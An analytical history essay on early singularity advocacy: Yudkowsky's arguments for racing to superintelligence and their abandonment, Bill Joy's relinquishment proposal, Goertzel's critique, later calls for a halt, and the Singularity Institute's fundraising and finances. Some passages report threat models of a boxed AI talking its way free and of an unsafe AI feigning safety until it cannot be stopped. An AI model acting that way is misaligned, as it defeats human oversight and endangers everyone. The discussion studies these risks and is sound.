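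The advantage of developing superintelligence before nanotechnology does not depend on nanotechnology being very dangerous. Let n be the chance that nanotechnology destroys humanity if it arrives first, and let a be the chance that superintelligence does.

- If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both, and the total risk is n + (1 − n)a.
- If superintelligence comes first and removes the danger from nanotechnology, the total risk is a.

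The difference is n(1 − a), which is never negative. Developing superintelligence first is therefore at least as safe, however dangerous superintelligence is, provided that it is equally dangerous in either order.

It probably isn't, since people who build it sooner have had less time to learn how to make it safe. Let h be the risk from a hurried superintelligence, and let a now be the risk from one built later with more preparation. Hurrying reduces the total risk only when

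h − a < n(1 − a).

The left side is the danger that hurrying adds. The right side is the danger from nanotechnology that hurrying removes, counting only the cases where humanity would have survived a superintelligence built later. The figures below are invented to show how the answer can change.

| Nanotechnology (n) | Hurried AI (h) | Prepared AI (a) | Total risk if hurried | Total risk if not | Safer choice |
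|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40% | 20% | 40% | 44% | Hurry |
| 10% | 40% | 20% | 40% | 28% | Prepare |
| 30% | 50% | 20% | 50% | 44% | Prepare |

With the first row's figures for AI, hurrying is the safer choice only if n is above 25%. Nobody in 2000 could estimate the danger from an uninvented technology that precisely. Yudkowsky wrote in the plan's appendix that estimates correct to within an order of magnitude should be enough for clear advice, and that people should not use this method to decide if small changes in the assumptions alter the advice. The argument meets this standard only for someone as pessimistic as he was. If n is 70% and a is 20%, the total risk without hurrying is 76%, and even a very dangerous hurried AI would lower it.

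### Bill Joy's call to give up the technologies

One way to avoid this choice is to develop neither technology. Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued for this in the *Wired* article *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). He grouped genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics together because their products might copy themselves. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and, for a time, closely guarded information, while the new technologies might let a small group cause mass destruction with knowledge alone. Joy counted robots more intelligent than people among the dangers, so he wanted to prevent what Yudkowsky's plan offered as the remedy.

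Joy considered two other ways to avoid the danger. Colonising space would leave most people behind on Earth, and the colonists might take humanity's problems with them. Drexler had proposed a protective system of nanomachines, a kind of immune system for the planet, but Joy thought it might attack the living world it was supposed to protect. That left relinquishment, his term for not developing the most dangerous technologies and "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

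His precedent was the United States' decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries, followed by international conventions against biological and chemical weapons. He admitted that checking compliance would be harder for technologies with large commercial uses. Checking would require inspections on an unprecedented scale, some loss of privacy, new protection for trade secrets, and scientists willing to report violations even if they suffered for it.

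The precedent is weaker than Joy suggested, because the Soviet Union signed the biological weapons convention and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme. A treaty can still be useful when some countries cheat, but Joy feared technologies with which a single violation might kill everyone.

Joy's readers were more sympathetic to him than the advocates were. According to *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000), a disappointed post to the Extropians' list, the magazine printed replies from 85 people, most of them generally favourable. Yudkowsky agreed that the threats Joy described were "more or less real" but called his remedies unworkable. He thought ending progress would not be enough, because the world already had enough networked computing power for AI. People would have to move technology backwards and keep it there forever, or a later generation would face the same problem.

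Max More made the fullest case against relinquishment in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He wrote that six billion people would never agree to give up technologies with such large medical and military benefits, and that governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which were easier to detect. If only responsible people complied, the most dangerous groups would gain an advantage. More also objected on moral grounds that relinquishment would leave billions of people to suffer from diseases that the new technologies might cure. He said it might not be the most ethical choice even if it improved humanity's odds of survival, though few people who take extinction seriously would agree.

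The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy, took a position between the two. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) argued that abandoning a whole field would drive it underground and leave terrorists with a monopoly on the expertise. He supported "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a ban on machines that could copy themselves in the natural environment. Designers could also make machines that had to fetch their copying instructions from a central server. He took some comfort from the history of computer viruses, which did little harm compared with the benefits of computers because defences had developed alongside them. But people improved those defences after suffering attacks, and nobody could learn from an attack that killed everyone. Kurzweil answered a similar objection by saying that people would respond much more vigorously to a deadlier threat.

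Bostrom agreed that no ban on a commercially valuable technology was likely to be completely effective. But he thought governments might have to restrict the use of assemblers, by force if necessary, until defences were ready, and he was prepared to justify a pre-emptive attack on a country that refused to join. For everything else he recommended "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them.

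The enforcement objection is strong against a permanent ban but much weaker against a delay. Even an imperfectly enforced agreement that held nanotechnology back for ten years would have given people ten more years to work on safe AI. Yudkowsky wanted more time too when he asked for war to be held off until he had nanocomputers. His plan also depended on enforcement, since its superintelligence was supposed to stop anyone from using nanotechnology to destroy the world. He and Joy disagreed mainly about whether people or a machine could do the enforcing.

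### What happened to nanotechnology

By the 2010 deadline, no one had built either the kind of seed AI Yudkowsky had planned or a general-purpose assembler. Between 2001 and 2003 the chemist Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the carbon molecule buckminsterfullerene, argued against Drexler that the basic physics and chemistry of atoms would always prevent assemblers from working. Their exchange ended without agreement.

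In 2004 Drexler said he wished he had never used the term "grey goo." That year he and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing would not need free-roaming machines that copy themselves, because fixed equipment in small factories could do the same work more efficiently. Grey goo would then exist only if someone built it deliberately. This removes most of the worry about accidents, but it doesn't answer Yudkowsky, who had feared deliberately built weapons all along.

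The timing did more damage to his argument. AI was supposed to be ten years behind nanotechnology, but it advanced much further, on conventional chips, while assemblers remained hypothetical. In 2022 the American supercomputer Frontier passed 10^18 operations a second, ten times the minimum that Yudkowsky had hoped to get from nanocomputers. In hindsight, the danger that nanotechnology would destroy humanity before 2020 (n) was close to zero, so any extra risk from hurrying AI would have been almost entirely a loss.

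A recent parody turned the race argument into a request for money. If 10^52 future lives are at stake, even a one-in-10^40 chance of saving them is worth a trillion lives. At $3,000 a life, donors should spend $3 quadrillion on rushing to build Friendly AI. This is a fair warning about multiplying huge numbers by invented probabilities, but Yudkowsky had not relied on tiny probabilities. He thought disaster was likely and close. That forecast was wrong, but even someone who cared only about the people then alive would have had to take it seriously.

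Advocates of haste can apply Bostrom's argument about the order to another danger, such as engineered diseases, if that danger is large enough. Nanotechnology itself is now usually treated as a risk of building AI sooner, not a reason to do so. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists it with bioweapons and drone swarms among the destructive technologies that rapid progress in AI might bring. If AI is what makes nanotechnology possible, building AI sooner also brings the weapons sooner, and people will be safer only if the AI, or whoever controls it, prevents their use.

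## Why act if the singularity is coming anyway, and the turn from speed to safety

The race against nanotechnology made sense only if people could change the order in which the two technologies arrived. Yet advocates also often said that the singularity was coming whatever anyone did. A sceptic could object that one more volunteer would add nothing if the singularity was certain, and that the forecast was much weaker than it sounded if it depended on volunteers, because there were hardly any in 2000.

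An event can be certain to happen while its date and quality remain open. Death is certain, for example, but doctors can often delay it and make it less painful. This objection overlooks that distinction by treating the singularity as either entirely fixed or entirely open.

Good's gamble helps distinguish work on speed from work on safety. Its expected value, leaving out the cost, was p × V × (2q − 1), where p is now the chance that the event happens, q is the chance that it is good if it happens, and V is the size of its effect.

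- Adding one percentage point to p adds 0.01 × V × (2q − 1).
- Adding one percentage point to q adds 0.01 × V × 2p.

If p is 90% and q is 60%, raising p by one percentage point gains 0.002V, while raising q by one point gains 0.018V, nine times as much. For anyone who thinks the event more likely than not, a point on q is worth more than a point on p, because 2p is then greater than 1 and 2q − 1 can't be. If the event is certain, nobody can raise p, and work on q is worth the most. If q is below one half, raising p does harm.

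Therefore, if the singularity is certain to happen, there is no case for working to bring it about, but there is a stronger case for working to make it go well. The formula leaves out timing, however, and gives no reason to think that anyone can raise q.

### Vinge's avalanche

Vinge argued in 1993 that if the singularity can happen, it will. Every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so outlawing it only ensures that someone else gets it first. He thought progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it".

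Competition explains well why companies and armies keep automating, since each step benefits whoever takes it. It explains less well why anyone would take the last step. A government that believed a machine would kill everyone, including its own citizens, would gain no advantage by building it first. The race continues to the end only if some competitor thinks the danger is small, or that it can control the machine when others could not. Some competitor probably will think so, but such beliefs can change.

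Vinge compared starting the singularity to starting an avalanche. People could choose the small push that began it, and some pushes might do less harm than others, though he admitted that nobody might know which. But the competition that he said made the singularity hard to prevent also left people few ways to guide it. Drexler had suggested confining a superhuman machine, or building rules into it, and using its results safely. Vinge answered that a mind running a million times faster than its keepers would have almost two years to think for every minute of theirs, and would find "helpful advice" that also set it free. Rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able than one without them, and competitors would prefer the dangerous version.

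Vinge therefore looked for a gentler route in *intelligence amplification*, making people more intelligent by combining them with computers instead of building a separate mind. His suggestions included letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments, designing software that makes a group cleverer than its members, and connecting nerves to chips. People might at least take part in such a singularity. But by the end of the essay, Vinge no longer claimed that this route was safer. One of his reviewers had pointed out that it could create a "rather sinister elite", and Vinge added that humans have evolved over millions of years to treat competition as deadly, so a mind built from nothing might be kinder than an enhanced person.

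How much anyone can guide the event also depends on its speed. In notes for a lecture twelve years later, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), Vinge found many reasons to be hopeful about a *soft takeoff*, a gradual transition, but very difficult to be optimistic about a *hard takeoff*, which would be over within about a hundred hours and give no obvious warning. He compared the start of a hard takeoff to an earthquake or, again, an avalanche, and thought it might be beyond any rational planning. In that case, people could guide it only by preparing without knowing when it would start.

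### A man with an idea

Ray Kurzweil did more than anyone to bring the singularity to a wide audience. In June 2002 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested on a mailing list that part of Kurzweil's motive was to nudge the event in a better direction. In *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2002) replied that Kurzweil wanted only to predict it. He wrote that whenever the two had talked, Kurzweil had met the idea of influencing the singularity with "blank incomprehension".

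Yudkowsky thought forecasters avoided saying that a particular project would improve the chances of a good singularity because this implies that, without the project, the singularity might go badly or not happen. A forecaster trying to convince an audience would see that as a weakness in the forecast. Kurzweil, for example, argued that engineers would reach AI by copying the brain region by region, which was easy to defend on television. By Yudkowsky's account, Kurzweil would never add that a theory of intelligence might get them there sooner.

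Yudkowsky also reported two remarks that he found bizarre. Kurzweil predicted superhuman AI for 2029 but said the singularity would not begin to "tear the fabric of human understanding" until 2040. When Yudkowsky asked why AIs that thought a million times faster than people wouldn't speed up technology, Kurzweil answered that such AIs were another reason to expect computing power to stay on its usual curve. Yudkowsky concluded that Kurzweil was describing ordinary technological progress, in which superintelligence would be one more product. Someone with this view has little reason to become an activist.

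These are one man's reports of conversations with someone he disagreed with, and Kurzweil's published work is only partly consistent with them. In 2000 Kurzweil had supported "fine-grained" relinquishment, which was an attempt to change how the future goes. He did treat the dates as more or less fixed, though, and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) defined a "Singularitarian" as someone who understands the event and has thought about what it means for his or her own life, which doesn't require doing any work. The complaint is therefore fair about whether and when the singularity happens, but exaggerated about how well it goes.

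Yudkowsky thought Kurzweil was probably helping anyway, because people who liked his books might search for the word "singularity" and find the Institute. He wanted Kurzweil to urge students into relevant professions or put some money into modelling the brain. Yudkowsky called Kurzweil a man with an idea, and wished he knew how to turn such people into "people with causes".

### As fast as possible, and as safely as possible

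At first, the goal was speed. In April 1999, *LIST* (Yudkowsky, 1999) invited people to join a new mailing list whose members wanted to bring about the singularity "as fast as possible". Yudkowsky asked for people with time, brains, influence or money, and expected to relax the entry standards for millionaires. He ruled out most discussion of ethics and of whether a given future was desirable in principle. Members were to discuss only immediate choices.

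Yudkowsky (2000) made the argument more fully in *The Singularitarian Principles*. Under his narrower meaning of "Singularitarian", a person had to act to make a singularity more likely, not just believe in it. He graded this action: 25% for helping when an opportunity came along, 50% for looking for opportunities, and 80% for planning and creating them. He also distinguished the singularity from destiny, which he defined as something that will happen regardless of what people do. The singularity, he wrote, is a natural event, which happens because people make it happen.

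He did think it nearly certain over a long enough period, though. If humanity survived another thousand years, he expected somebody to build an AI or enhance a brain, whatever the safeguards. He was unsure whether a superintelligence or a superweapon, by which he meant nanotechnology, would come first. This is a reasonable answer to the sceptic, because an event can be almost inevitable if humanity survives and still depend on what a few people do in the next ten years.

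Yudkowsky then argued against waiting. He said that delay would not change humanity's basic options, but would condemn people already alive to die of old age, and all four of his grandparents were still living. He also argued that the coercion needed for a long delay would drive the work underground, probably into the hands of rogue states or terrorists.

The first of these reasons is the weakest. A later generation might face the same options with much better odds, if people used the time to learn how to build the machine safely. In 2000 Yudkowsky saw little to learn, because he believed a superintelligence would probably be "super-ethical" without any help. He even wrote that if every possible superintelligence would exterminate humanity, creating one might still be a goal everyone could share, since dying to create something better was less pointless than dying of old age. The value of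 q hardly matters to someone who accepts that argument.

Gordon Worley, who edited the *Singularitarian FAQ*, wrote that Singularitarians regard the singularity as inevitable and therefore emphasise making it safe. That conclusion follows if the singularity is certain. But in another answer he wrote that they wanted it "as soon as possible and as safely as possible", because it would save millions of lives. He also expected that if it had not happened by 2030, some disaster had probably prevented it, so by "inevitable" he meant that it would happen unless something else destroyed civilisation first.

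The wishes for speed and safety conflict whenever safety takes time. Worley thought that an AI built at the time of writing would very probably be unfriendly, dumb or evil, and that the danger would fall significantly within a few years. If only people then alive count, and a superintelligence would end death, a year's delay is worthwhile when it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about one percentage point. A significant fall within a few years should be larger than that, so waiting seems better by his own estimates.

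Worley answered that the same research brings the singularity closer and makes it safer. If so, working faster both shortens the wait and improves the chance of a good outcome. This is true of some research. A better understanding of how a program represents its goals, for example, might help with both. But faster chips bring the singularity closer without making anyone's goals better, and a proof that a program will keep its goals may not bring the singularity any closer. Worley's answer assumes that building the machine will also make it safe with little extra work.

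### Safety as a small extra cost

Yudkowsky (2001) supplied the missing estimate in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a near-book-length design published that June. He expected a project to spend at most a tenth as many programmer-hours on making its AI friendly as on the rest of the AI. If added at the end, this work would lengthen a ten-year project by at most a year. A rival would gain less from skipping it than from having more money or cleverer staff, so one team could aim to be both first and safe.

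Yudkowsky recommended designing for the worst case. A cautious accountant planning a toll bridge assumes half the expected traffic, while a cautious engineer assumes ten times as much, most of it heavy trucks. Yudkowsky wanted AI designers to plan like the engineer and assume that the AI would improve itself within hours or weeks, that nobody could switch it off, and that they would get only one try.

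He also had a new argument for speed that did not assume superintelligence would be good by default. As computers get faster, building an AI takes less skill, because brute force can replace understanding, but making the AI friendly takes as much understanding as before. The longer people wait, the more builders there will be who can create an AI but can't make it friendly. With enough computing power, someone might even create an AI by accident. The best time to build a Friendly AI was therefore soon after AI first became possible, while only the most capable researchers could build any AI.

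This argument holds up better than the one about nanotechnology. Companies have since made their leading models by using enormous amounts of computing to train networks they only partly understand, which is closer to the case he feared than to the one he planned for. But he showed only that it is dangerous to let computing run ahead of research on friendliness. That is a reason to start the research early, but it justifies building the machine early only if nobody can slow the advance of computing.

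Being first mattered because he expected a single AI to become far more powerful than everything else. He considered a future with many superintelligences, each built by a different group and ruling its own territory. Most might be good, but if people kept creating them, sooner or later one would be an aggressor and take over every neighbour it could overpower. He thought a successful Friendly AI would probably decide to act as a kind of operating system for the solar system, stopping people from harming one another but otherwise leaving them free. It could prevent a later disaster only if it arrived before the bad AI did.

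Yudkowsky rejected Joy's proposal to give up the technology. He argued that a country can keep cloning rare, which may be enough, but that a ban on a technology like AI must succeed everywhere and for good, because the damage is done if anyone develops it once. As a test, he asked supporters of a ban to get rid of all nuclear weapons first, since those have few civilian uses. He feared that frightened people might choose a small chance of complete safety over a lower total risk. For example, they might prefer a plan with a 5% chance of avoiding danger entirely and a 95% chance of leading to a 90% risk of extinction, which is a total risk of 85.5%, to a plan with a 20% risk.

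He did not favor regulation either, because he doubted that anyone could write an enforceable law that would guarantee a friendly machine. He preferred to trust that the brightest researchers would lead the field and be the most likely to handle the problem well. He wrote that anyone who wants to influence the order in which technologies arrive should choose one and speed it up, since this needs no majority and begins to have an effect with the first supporter.

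In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Bill Hibbard (2003) called this neglect of politics a fundamental error. His objection is strong because nothing ensures that the team most able to build an AI will also be willing to spend time on its safety, and a team afraid of losing its lead has a reason to neglect safety. Yudkowsky's doubts about whether legislators would understand the problem were reasonable, but they also apply to investors and company directors.

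### The premise that changed

Yudkowsky later described in a series of essays how he came to favour speed and why he stopped. As a teenager he prized intelligence above everything else. When someone objected that being clever has nothing to do with being good, he took this for a familiar way of belittling clever people. His own ethics had come from thinking, so he inferred that "superintelligence would necessarily imply supermorality", as he put it in *My Childhood Death Spiral*.

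By 1997 he had an argument for it, which he reconstructed in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*.

1. Either life has a meaning or it does not.
2. If it does not, all outcomes are equally good, so this possibility makes no difference to any decision.
3. If it does, people have failed to find the meaning in 2,500 years of philosophy, and a superintelligence could find it.
4. So people should build a superintelligence.

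Anyone who objected that the machine might wipe out humanity had to be saying either that wiping out humanity was right or that nothing was right, and neither was a reason not to build it.

The argument leaves out a third possibility, that killing everyone is wrong and the machine does it anyway. Yudkowsky had assumed that a mind which discovered what was right would necessarily do it. If that is false, a machine could understand ethics perfectly and have no interest in acting on it. Even if the assumption were true, step 4 would not be a reason to hurry, since a superintelligence built a century later could answer the question equally well.

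He abandoned the assumption in stages. Until 2000 he wanted any superintelligence, by whatever method looked promising. According to *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he began to study friendliness as a contingency plan, in case life turned out to have no meaning for a machine to discover. By 2001 he had accepted that AI could be dangerous. He gave up on an open project that would try everything at once, but he still meant to start programming as soon as the Institute had the money. Because his confidence fell gradually, he was never forced to rethink the plan, and he repaired the arguments for it instead.

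Yudkowsky (2008) recalled in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that the break came in late 2002, when he looked again at his 1997 proposals and saw what they would have done if anyone had carried them out. He decided he had to say "I don't know how to do this yet" and stop.

| Period | Would a superintelligence be good? | How hard is it to make one good? | What Yudkowsky wanted to do |
|---|---|---|---|
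| 1996–2000 | Probably, because intelligence brings ethics | No special effort needed | Build any superintelligence as fast as possible |
| 2001–2002 | Only if someone designs it to be | About a tenth of the work, or less | Build a Friendly AI as fast as possible |
| From late 2002 | Only if someone designs it to be | Harder than anyone yet understood | Solve the problem before building anything |

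The case for speed first rested on the premise that superintelligence is good by default. Yudkowsky replaced that premise with the belief that friendliness would be easy to achieve, which still supported speed. The case failed once that belief was abandoned too. If nobody knows how to build a good superintelligence, getting there a year sooner leaves one less year to find out how. The lives that an early success would have saved don't count in favor of speed, because an early attempt would fail.

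Yudkowsky also stopped comparing himself with his rivals. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* argues that being more careful than the others is not enough reason for a project to go ahead, because even the best project available may kill everyone. He thought AI researchers gave too much weight to the danger of coming second because they could imagine someone else getting the headlines more vividly than their own mistake followed by "six billion thuds". He eventually called everything he had written up to 2002 obsolete, including the Principles, the plan of 2000 and *Creating Friendly AI*.

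### Whether the careful can matter

The new position revived the sceptic's question. In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, the AI researcher Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind two years later, argued that solving friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AI. He concluded that anyone who insisted on solving friendliness before building an AI was unlikely to be the first to build one, and so unlikely to affect humanity's future. He also thought that someone working without a concrete design would miss important problems.

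Yudkowsky answered that friendliness was a constraint on the whole design of an AI, which ruled out most of the possible ways to build one, and could not be added to a finished system. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, added that getting somewhere faster is pointless unless the destination is good. Carl Shulman, who later co-wrote the Institute's paper on catastrophic risks, was more sympathetic to racing. He granted that a project can be right to drop some precautions when its rivals are even more reckless, but warned that people would apply this reasoning in a biased way.

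A small calculation shows what divides them. Let f be the chance that the careful project finishes first, s the chance that its AI is good, and o the chance that a rival's AI is good. The chance of a good outcome is then

o + f × (s − o).

Suppose, for illustration, that f is 5%, s is 80% and o is 10%. The total is 13.5%. If the project drops precautions so that f rises to 20% and s falls to 30%, the total rises only to 14%. If s falls to 25%, the total is 13%. If rivals respond by taking less care, so that o drops to 8%, the total is at most 12.4%. A project can know that racing helps only if it can estimate its own safety to within a few points, and every project has a motive to overestimate it. Nesov's point concerns the case where s falls as low as o, so winning gains nothing.

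Legg objects that f is close to zero. If he is right, the careful project contributes almost nothing by building a machine, but it can still raise o by discovering things that the eventual winner uses. With f at 5%, raising o by one percentage point adds 0.95 points to the total, while raising s by one point adds 0.05. A small organisation therefore does far more good by making other people's machines safer than by making its own safer, provided that those people listen.

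Yudkowsky and colleagues took roughly this course in 2010. They wrote that the Institute did not claim to know whether an intelligence explosion would go well, and that intervening would be pointless if the outcome were predetermined. They also said the Institute was too small to do the research itself and hoped to start others on it. They wanted work on programs that rewrite themselves while keeping their goals, on copying the brains of people whose motives are known, on models of how AI might grow, and on international cooperation to avoid an arms race that the least careful competitor would win. Computer scientists, economists and governments could all take part, and the Institute did not have to build a seed AI first.

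The paper still describes the benefits of superintelligence, including an end to many diseases. These benefits had been the reason to hurry in 1996, but the paper presents them as one reason why a worldwide ban would be hard to enforce.

### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

Ben Goertzel, who had been the Institute's director of research while running his own AI project, thought the Institute had become far too afraid of advanced AI. In an October 2010 blog post, he attacked what he called its "Scary Idea", the claim that building an advanced AI without first having something like a proof of its safety would very probably end the human race. He agreed that advanced AI was dangerous, but he could not find a clear written argument that disaster was the likely result, so he pieced one together from conversations and scattered essays.

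In Goertzel's version, the argument began with the claim that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not care about people. He replied that nobody would pick one at random, since programmers would design the AI and teach it among humans. The next step was that human values are so complicated and fragile that a rough copy would soon drift into something terrible, especially in a hard (very sudden) takeoff. He saw no good evidence for the fragility and thought such a takeoff unlikely. He also doubted that anyone could work out a theory of safe AI in advance, and expected researchers to learn it by building and studying early systems, as Legg had suggested.

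In the Institute's paper of that year, Yudkowsky and colleagues answered some of this without relying on random minds. They argued that almost any goal gives an AI a use for energy and materials that people need to survive, so an AI can be deadly without being hostile. They added that an unsafe AI might imitate a safe one until it was too powerful to stop, since being destroyed would prevent it from reaching its goals. If that is right, experiments on early systems could give false comfort where it matters most. They also listed reasons to expect a fast explosion, such as a surplus of cheap hardware for running many copies.

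That is a good reason to worry about a disaster, but it does not show that one is very likely. The authors wrote only that such AIs "might" imitate benevolence and that a broad range of designs "may" appear safe, which is weaker than what the Scary Idea requires. Goertzel, however, had not shown that teaching would work on a mind much more capable than its teachers. Most safety researchers have since worked in the order he proposed, by studying systems that companies have already built. He and the Institute disagreed about whether lessons from such systems would still apply to a superintelligence.

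Goertzel also accepted that a working theory might come too late. According to *Friendly artificial intelligence*, an archived Wikipedia article, he believed people could not create a Friendly AI with current knowledge, and suggested they might build an "AI Nanny" instead. This mildly superhuman machine would have powers of surveillance, guard against dangers such as nanotechnology, and hold back other AIs until somebody had solved the safety problem. In proposing it, Goertzel conceded that delay is valuable. But people would have to trust the nanny with control over the world before they had a theory that justified doing so.

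### Halting it or building it

In early 2024 the Institute's successor, MIRI, put policy and public communication ahead of its technical research because it no longer expected that research to succeed in time. It has since urged governments to reach an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, a step Yudkowsky had called impossible in 2001. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, made the case for a halt in their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

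A wider group took a similar position in October 2025 in the Statement on Superintelligence, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute organised. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the researchers whose work led to modern AI. The prohibition would end once both conditions were met, so a signatory can still share every hope that the early advocates had for superintelligence.

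The AI company Anthropic thinks advanced AI may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history, but develops it for a reason Vinge would have recognised. It is betting that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier than to leave it to others. In terms of the earlier formula, Anthropic is trying to raise f while keeping s well above o. It also hopes to raise o by publishing research and setting an example.

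The word "regardless" is the weak point of this bet, because a company that joins a race also speeds it up. Its products give competitors something to beat, and its success attracts investors to the whole field. If several companies each entered because the others had, the competition they regard as inevitable would consist largely of companies that reasoned the same way. The bet may still be right for a single company that cannot stop the others, but it is not an argument against an agreement that would stop all of them.

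Such an agreement has to overcome an objection that Yudkowsky himself raised in 2001, when he predicted that a ban would slow careful builders and leave AI development to less careful ones. For now, training a leading model takes large data centres and specialised chips that only a few companies make, so inspectors would know where to look. But Yudkowsky had also argued that as computing gets cheaper, AI comes within reach of smaller countries, then smaller groups, and finally a single programmer. If that is still true, a halt becomes harder to enforce with every year that governments wait.

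## How the Singularity Institute asked for money

An organisation that hopes to make other people's machines safer has to pay its staff long before anyone can tell whether it has succeeded, and the advocates first hoped that one rich person would provide the money. In 1996, four years before the Institute existed, a member of the Extropians' list wrote in *Plan in Advance* that the backer might be "that Netscape guy, Andersson or something", meaning Marc Andreessen, whose web browser company had just made him a millionaire at 24. The writer wanted complete plans ready for any sum from $100,000 to $10 billion. The plans would list the leading researchers, with their salaries and what they could do with more money, and venture capitalists, with notes on how generous and how controlling each one was.

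### Ten dollars a month

The Institute had to start with much smaller gifts, through appeals such as its 2002 page "Why Small Donations Matter". In a passage that a LessWrong user quoted in 2011, it based part of its case for small gifts on American tax law. A public charity usually had to get at least a third of its support from the general public, though it could sometimes qualify with 10%. A gift from one person counted towards that share only up to 2% of the charity's total support over four years. The IRS's *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements* keeps the one-third and 10% thresholds but now measures support over five years.

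Suppose one donor provides most of a charity's money and the rest comes from small gifts. Of every $100 the charity receives, only $2 of the large donor's share counts as public support, so small gifts have to supply about $31 to bring public support to a third. Each dollar of small gifts therefore allows the large donor to give about $2.20. Small gifts have this multiplying effect only when a large donor wants to give more and the limit prevents it. The Institute said that the limit was a constraint and that it was "running short on public support".

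Tyler Emerson, the Institute's new executive director, made a broader appeal in its first newsletter, *The SIAI Voice* (Emerson, 2004). He wanted major donors to match up to $10,000 in gifts, all of it to pay Yudkowsky "a subsistence salary". Yudkowsky's theory of Friendly AI had to be complete enough before the Institute could responsibly start building anything. The newsletter lists everyone who gave in March and April. Five people gave monthly, between $10 and $150 each. Two gave $200 once, Mikko Rauhala gave $1,200, and Edwin Evans gave $7,000, more than three quarters of the total. The appeal for Yudkowsky's salary ran from July to October and raised $35,000, according to *Singularity Institute* (2011), a Wikipedia article copied onto a blog.

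Emerson argued that intelligence determines how well people solve problems, so a safe singularity would make every humanitarian problem easier to solve, including Alzheimer's disease and AIDS. He called this a rare opportunity for "rational philanthropy". The Institute had long made this argument about what a superintelligence could do, and Emerson addressed it to people who might otherwise give to medical research. He also told donors that the design for the AI was close to completion and that the Institute was recruiting programmers to join the two it had. A donor who believed him would have expected to help pay for the world's first general AI. The Institute never built it, and in practice the money paid for research and writing.

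### Thiel's reason and Tallinn's

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, began giving to the Institute in 2006. *The $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge* (2011), an appeal for donations, quotes him explaining why. As an investor, he always looked for leverage and asked, "Where can a small amount make a big difference?" He thought the Institute had talented people working on the right problem and had done a great deal with very little money.

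Thiel's reasoning makes sense for a neglected problem, because the first few researchers can do the most obvious work, which is no longer available to the hundredth. But an organisation doesn't have leverage just because it is small, and many tiny organisations achieve nothing. In investing, leverage also multiplies losses as well as gains.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave a different reason. In December 2010 he and Evans offered to match gifts to the Institute up to a total of $125,000. The appeal, *Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge*, quotes him as expecting machines to overtake people in intelligence this century and steer history from then on. "We have only one shot at getting the transition right", he said, and he had found no organisation on his side of the planet that took the problem as seriously as the Institute did.

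If there is only one chance, nobody can learn from a failed attempt, so the problem is important and preparation matters more than usual. Tallinn concluded that the importance of the Institute's work "cannot be overestimated". That is a separate claim, because a group can work on the most important problem without making any progress on it. His point about the lack of alternatives was fair but not quite complete, since Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute had been studying existential risk at Oxford since 2005. Tallinn helped to found a similar centre at Cambridge in 2012, so later donors had more choice.

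### Whether matching doubles a gift

Both appeals told donors that a backer would match every dollar. The summer 2011 appeal called this a chance to "double your impact". One LessWrong user doubted that claim and asked what the backers would do with their money if nobody else donated. If they would give it to the Institute anyway, the match would not increase the impact of a donor's gift.

One of the backers answered that he had $1,100 to spare. If the appeal reached only 80% of its target, he would give 80% of the money and spend the rest on a party. A commenter on a similar appeal, *Singularity Institute featured on Philanthroper*, worked out that a matched dollar brings in more than one dollar and at most two, because most backers have not decided in advance how much they will give over their lives. If there is an 80% chance that the backer's dollar would have reached the Institute eventually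 even without the match, the donor's dollar brings in $1.20.

A backer can also use a match to see how many other people care. Commenters remembered that Thiel had offered $400,000 on these terms in 2007 and that donors had claimed only part of it. One put the amount claimed at about $270,000, and another suspected that the shortfall had made Thiel give less afterwards.

### The accounts

An outsider deciding whether to donate went through the Institute's tax filings for 2002 to 2009 and published the results in *SIAI* (2011). The filings showed that the Institute did not lose money or live on small gifts from enthusiasts, both of which the writer had expected.

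- **Income.** It grew steadily and rose sharply from 2006, when large donors arrived. In 2007 Thiel gave $125,000, Robert Zahra $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000. These three gifts, $323,000 in all, made up most of that year's donations.
- **Spending.** The Institute spent less than it received in every year except 2008, when it used up money left over from 2007. It paid Yudkowsky through research grants until 2005 and by salary from 2006. Total pay for its officers then fell for several years while spending on programmes grew.
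- **The Singularity Summit.** The 2007 conference cost about $102,000. The Institute began charging for admission in 2008, and by 2010 the event made a small profit.
- **Reserves.** They would not have covered a year's spending. In 2009 the Institute also reported a theft of $118,803, which it was trying to recover through the courts.

In February 2011 the Institute described its costs in an interview with GiveWell (2011), a nonprofit that researches charities for donors. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000 a year, the president Michael Vassar $60,000, the chief operating officer $50,000 and Salamon $36,000. A programme for visiting researchers cost about $15,000 a month, mostly for room, board and small stipends. Together, the four salaries and the programme cost about $406,000 a year.

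A later survey of the field, *Opportunities for individual donors in AI safety*, reports that small donors supplied a substantial part of the Institute's budget between 2000 and 2010. This description is more accurate for the early years than for 2007. But even the Institute's largest donors were small by the standards of philanthropy, and someone with a good salary could give enough to matter. One person wrote a cheque for $13,200 during the 2010 challenge.

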